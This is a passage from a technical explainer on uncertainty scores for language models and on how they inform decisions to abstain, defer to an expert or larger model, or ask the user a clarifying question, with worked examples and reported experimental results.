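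The extra answers must also be independent draws from the true answer distribution. A second doctor can read the same scan, but each patient has only one health outcome, as Ahdritz and colleagues point out. Two web pages that copied the same source wouldn't be independent. And if most people share a misconception, the model may learn to predict exactly how they respond, in which case V would be 0 even though their answer is false.

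Neither method has been shown to work on a large pretrained language model. Johnson and colleagues tested theirs on ambiguous images, a navigation task and synthetic text about the digits of π, and Ahdritz and colleagues tested theirs on image classification.

### What the extra information costs

The table compares the resources needed for five-model ensembles and for the set-ups described above. The last column gives the computation per question as a multiple of what one model needs to produce one answer.

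| Method | Extra information | Cost before use | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | How other training runs would answer | Four more full training runs | 5 |
| Adapter ensemble | How other fine-tuning runs would answer | Four more fine-tuning runs | 5 |
| Cross-model comparison | How other developers' models answer | None if the models are available | About 10 |
| Draft models | How smaller models would answer | Fine-tuning the drafts and a stand-in for the average | 1.75 to 3.25 |
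| Expert signals | Internal patterns that accompany errors | Labelled answers and a small classifier | About 3 |
| Pair training | How one real answer changes the prediction | Training with two answers per question | About 2 |
| Higher-order calibration, post hoc | How real answers vary among inputs with the same prediction | k new answers for each calibration input | About 1 |

Cross-model comparison took 392 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 244 seconds for sampling ten answers from one model, mostly because the system had to load five models in turn. Pair training and higher-order calibration need little extra computation per question, but they require the extra work of collecting independent answers, which sampling from the finished model cannot replace.

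## Which uncertainty does a decision to abstain or defer need?

Extra models and training data are worthwhile only if they improve what a system does. When a system is uncertain about its answer, it can abstain, pass the question to a person or a stronger model, or ask the user what they meant. These actions help in different circumstances, so an uncertainty score that suits one may not suit another.

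### When to abstain

C. K. Chow published the basic rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of λ. The expected loss from answering is then the probability of being wrong, so the system should abstain when that probability exceeds λ. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability. If λ is 0.2, the system should answer whenever its best answer has more than an 80% chance of being right, whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

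The reason the model might be wrong doesn't matter either. A model that gives 0.5/0.5 for both a fair coin and *kichwa* has a 50% chance of being wrong about each, so with λ = 0.2 it should abstain on both. A system that relied on a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would do worse, because the measure would be 0 for the coin, and the system would guess and be wrong half the time. Abstention depends on total uncertainty, so a score can work well for it without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

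We do have to convert the score into a probability of error, using a set of questions with known answers, but calibration isn't enough. The earlier model, which is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, is calibrated. Yet with λ = 0.3, the system would abstain on every question, for an average loss of 0.3. An ideal selector would withhold only the wrong answers, for an average loss of 0.12. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the gap between real and ideal selectors into five parts, and shows that calibration alone can't fix the part that comes from ranking answers badly.

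### When passing a question on helps

Whether to defer also depends on who receives the question. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that a system should defer only if the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using the second model. The same rule applies to deferring to a human expert.

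Suppose an error has a loss of 1, deferral has a loss of 0.2, and the model has a confidence of 0.5 in its answer to each of two questions. One question is about the result of a future coin toss, and the other is about an obscure fact.

| Question | Model is right | Expert is right | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Obscure fact | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

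The best choice is to defer only the factual question, for a total loss of 0.75. An entropy threshold can't do this because the model's entropy is 0.693 nats for both questions. It must defer both, for a loss of 0.95, or neither, for a loss of 1.

A good epistemic score would separate these two questions, but it would also include ignorance that the expert can't remove. If nobody had ever recorded the fact, the model would be just as ignorant and the expert couldn't help. The decision to defer should depend on the part of the model's ignorance that this particular expert can remove.

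Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold is still optimal when the second model is equally likely to be right on every question, because the first model's confidence then determines the difference between the two models' chances of being right. The threshold can fail when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are random (as with the coin), or when the questions change after training. To address this, they train a small model on questions with known answers to predict how much better the second model will do.

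A test of semantic entropy shows how much the two tasks differ in practice. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) paired the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and gave them 250 GSM8K problems. They computed the entropy from ten answers by the small model, then scored it against three targets.

| What the entropy should predict | AUROC |
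|---|---|
| The small model is wrong | 0.871 |
| The small model is wrong and the large one is right | 0.734 |
| The large model is wrong | 0.639 |

On a second sample of 150 problems, the first two figures were 0.863 and 0.648. The large model could correct only about a third of the small model's errors, so deferring based on a score that is good at detecting errors will pass it many questions that it also gets wrong. The large model answered 48.4% of the problems correctly, perhaps partly because the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens.

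Routing by entropy still worked. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for sending the same number at random. It was also more accurate than sending every problem to the large model, because the small model solved some problems that the large one got wrong.

But drawing ten samples for every question made this policy use more compute than always using the large model. If one answer from the large model takes as much compute as 12 from the small one, the policy uses the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per question, compared with 12 for the large model alone. With five samples, the AUROC for the small model's errors hardly changed, and several settings used less compute than always using the large model, with no loss of accuracy. The compute figures are estimated from the number of weights, not measured.

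Pishehvar and colleagues also checked whether entropy merely tracked how hard a question looked. On synthetic arithmetic, entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while a formula based on the number of digits and operations had 0.839 and 0.830, so the ten samples added no reliable information beyond what was in the question's text. On GSM8K, entropy did much better than the number of steps in the reference solution, which predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.649.

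Testing of the signal was stopped on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity, because neither model knew enough of the answers. The small model had a lot of epistemic uncertainty, but the large model couldn't reduce it. Searching for the answers might have helped more.

### When to ask the user

Asking the user makes sense when the user has the missing information. Lin and colleagues describe a rule for choosing the question whose answer should most reduce the entropy of what the user might want, and asking it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. They also note that asking users for facts they may not know wastes their time, and that searching can't reveal which of two meanings a user intended.

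Reducing entropy doesn't always improve the decision, though. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a two-headed one, asking which coin the user means lowers the entropy by 0.216 nats on average. But if the system must name an outcome, no answer is better than "heads" for either coin, so it will be right 75% of the time whether or not it asks.

The question becomes useful if the system can also abstain. Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3. Without asking, the system should answer "heads", with an expected loss of 0.25. After asking, it can answer "heads" for the two-headed coin, with no loss, and abstain for the fair one, with a loss of 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.15, so asking is worth a loss of up to 0.1.

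Variation among sampled answers is a poor sign that a question is ambiguous, because answers also vary when the model doesn't know the answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) raises this objection to methods that answer several clarified versions of a question, such as Walha and colleagues'. Its own method estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations, without generating answers. It detected ambiguous questions better, used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, and gave estimates less correlated with epistemic uncertainty.

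Current models also tend not to act on the ambiguity they detect. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise ambiguous questions but typically answered more than 95% of the time and rarely asked for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave models unclear instructions for placing pieces, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too few clarifying questions to show that they asked at the right moments. A designer therefore can't assume a model will ask when it should, even if its internal signals are good.

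### Errors below the lowest threshold

Semantic entropy can't go below 0, which limits how strict an abstention rule can be. Suppose 60 out of 100 answers have an entropy of 0, and nine of those are wrong. The nine have the same score as the 51 correct answers, so the strictest threshold that accepts any answers gives an error rate of 15% among those it accepts. A system that must keep this rate below 10% would have to refuse every question.

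Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral with 3 to 8 billion weights on TriviaQA and two medical datasets, BioASQ and MedicalQA. Many of Qwen's wrong answers on TriviaQA had zero entropy. With Ministral on BioASQ, no entropy-based score could bring the error rate below 15% while letting the model answer a useful share of questions.

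To fix this, they combined the entropy with the output of a probe of the model's activations. They trained the probe on 700 questions per dataset, with answers that another language model had marked right or wrong. The table averages their results over the four models. The "target miss" is the average difference between the error rate they aimed for, which ranged from 5% to 30%, and the error rate they got on new questions.

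| Dataset | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, entropy and probe | Target miss, entropy | Target miss, entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.109 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.494 |

For semantic entropy, these averages improved only on TriviaQA, although Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The gain on TriviaQA came from Gemma and from Qwen, whose AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910. Llama and Ministral did better with entropy alone. Combining the probe with the average probability of the answer's tokens helped more, raising the AUROC from 0.646 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.662 to 0.726 on BioASQ.

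Each test used only about 150 questions, so small differences may be due to chance. The very large misses on MedicalQA arise partly because the measure penalises a system that refuses everything, and the models answered fewer than a quarter of those questions correctly. The evidence for the failure is therefore stronger than the evidence for this remedy. A probe can separate answers that all have zero entropy, but its reliability has to be checked for each model and subject.

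### Does training a model to abstain work better?

Developers can train a model to decline questions instead of applying a threshold to a finished model. One such method, TruthRL, rewards the model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training improves the model's choice of which questions to decline or just its answers.

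They compare methods that answer the same share of questions, c, and split the error rate among those answers exactly:

error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions, A is the net number of answers that training corrected divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

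Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong when it answers them all. If it declines 20, including 15 it would have got wrong, it makes 25 errors in 80 answers, an error rate of 31.3%. Here D is 0.75 and A is 0. If training also corrects four of the remaining errors, A is 0.05 and the error rate falls to 26.3%, although the model is no better at choosing what to decline.

Across three models and three sets of factual questions, D was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a semantic-entropy threshold applied to the original model. TruthRL's advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1%. TruthRL chose better than a weaker score, the average probability of the answer's tokens, for which D was 59.5%.

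Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's when both answered the same share of questions, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention-training methods. The small lead over TruthRL came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly better on average for the other two models.

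A threshold also gives more control over how often the model answers than a training reward does. Changing TruthRL's reward for declining and retraining the model moved the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. But training for accuracy can damage the signals a threshold relies on. For Llama-3.1-8B, such training often substantially reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy and other scores taken from the model itself, while a probe retrained on the new activations held up better. A threshold chosen before further training may therefore stop working.

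### Thresholds with a guarantee

A designer can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee, whatever the score measures. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this in three steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and record the score of each of the model's answers and whether it is wrong.
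2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers n and the errors among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
3. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the target. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

The simplest bound is

observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the chance that the bound is too low. With δ = 0.05, 30 errors among 500 accepted answers give a bound of 11.5%, which fails a 10% target. The same 6% error rate among 1,000 answers gives 9.9%, which passes. A tighter bound, Clopper–Pearson, uses the exact binomial distribution and gives about 8% for the 500 answers.

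The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers. If a model is wrong 25% of the time, about 25% of the answers accepted with random scores would be wrong at any threshold. The method would therefore almost always find no threshold that meets a 10% error target, and the system would meet the guarantee by answering nothing.

A better score therefore allows more answers for the same guarantee. The table shows results for semantic entropy on TriviaQA with a 5% target error rate and the tighter bound. The researchers split the data into calibration and test questions in 100 different ways.

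| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Share answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B made almost the same number of errors overall, but Llama could answer far more questions. Qwen2.5-14B was the most accurate model but could answer fewer questions than Llama. Entropy must have separated right from wrong answers better for Llama than for the other two models.

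The formal guarantee doesn't quite cover these experiments. Testing many thresholds gives more chances for a bound to be too low, so the theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou skip this correction, citing a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order as justification. That procedure normally stops at the first failure, but their algorithm continues testing. The average error rate on test questions still stayed below the target, except in two cases where few splits had produced a threshold.

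What counts as an error also depends on the grading method. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so some false answers may have passed.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Suppose 2% of accepted answers to everyday questions and 20% of accepted answers to specialist questions are wrong. If 80% of the accepted answers are to everyday questions, the overall error rate is 5.6%. If that share falls to 40%, the error rate rises to 12.8%, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Even without such a shift, a 6% guarantee applies only to the overall error rate, so it can hold while 20% of accepted answers to specialist questions are wrong.

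### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a system that works through a task in steps, for example by searching, reading and then answering. Errors can build up over these steps. If an agent is 95% confident in every step but each succeeds only 90% of the time, multiplying its confidence across 20 independent steps gives a 36% chance of success, but the true chance is 12%.

Perfect calibration at each step wouldn't solve the problem, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed in exactly the same cases, and 0% if one succeeds only when the other fails.

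They also measured how well agents predict their own success. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, taking up to six steps for each, and stated at every step how likely its final answer was to be right. It succeeded on 65.7% of the questions. At the first step it underestimated its chances by 17 percentage points on average, and at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached, it overestimated them by 32.

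Pooling all the steps hid this change, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Adjusting the stated probabilities reduced the pooled calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the adjusted probabilities were still far too high at the late steps, when the agent was about to commit to an answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was a better agent but was not better calibrated. It succeeded on 71.7% of the same questions, with a pooled calibration error of 0.248, and was overconfident at every step. Lin and colleagues compared Qwen's stated probabilities with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. The baseline had a lower calibration error (0.046) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.562 compared with 0.591), but neither difference was statistically reliable.

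These experiments tested stated confidence, not semantic entropy, noise injection or dataset variances, so they don't show how those scores would behave in an agent. They do show that a test of those scores should report results for each stage of a task and compare the scores with the number of steps taken.

Whether to defer also depends on timing. If an agent has a 30% chance of having chosen the wrong file, asking is useful before it deletes the file but not afterwards. The risk is the same, so a threshold on risk can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that thresholding risk is optimal only if the benefit of intervening always rises with the risk. *ReDAct* (2026) checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and passes the choice to a larger model if the smaller one's uncertainty is too high. But because it uses only the smaller model's uncertainty,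 it can also defer choices that the larger model is no better at making.

### Choosing a score for each action

A designer can justify a different score for each action, provided the tests match the decision.

| Action | Score | Test it on | Failures to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Calibrated probability that the answer is wrong | Marked answers to the kinds of question users ask | Confident errors; too many refusals |
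| Defer | Expected improvement from this expert, less the cost | Questions that both the system and the expert have answered | Questions the expert also gets wrong; right answers that the expert replaces with wrong ones |
| Ask | Expected improvement from the user's reply, less the cost | Unclear and clear requests, with the intended meaning known | Needless questions; unclear requests answered without asking |

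Semantic entropy or noise injection can be a reasonable choice for abstention if it predicts errors on the designer's own questions, and the designer doesn't have to claim that it measures epistemic uncertainty. Good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs are not enough, since *probly* found that methods can detect them well but do poorly at selective prediction. If many of the designer's questions have several valid answers, the test set should contain the same proportion of them.

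None of these scores alone can justify deferral, because none contains information about the expert. They can be inputs to a model that predicts the expert's advantage. To keep that model accurate, the system should also send the expert a small random sample of the questions it would normally answer itself. Otherwise, it would have data on the expert's performance only for the questions it already defers.

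Monitoring abstention requires checking a random sample of accepted answers, including the most confident ones. Users won't report every error, and the error rate can rise if the kinds of question change, even if the score's threshold stays the same. The confidence bound used to choose the threshold can also show whether the sample is large enough to support the target error rate.

Random checks can measure how often a model confidently repeats a wrong answer, but they won't catch every case. If all ten samples translate *kichwa* as "tail", no entropy threshold can reject that answer without also rejecting correct translations on which all ten samples agree. Catching the error requires another source of information, such as a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong, a model from another developer or a dictionary. The probe may miss the error and the other model may make the same one,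 so where a mistake would be serious, the system should look the answer up even when the uncertainty score is low.
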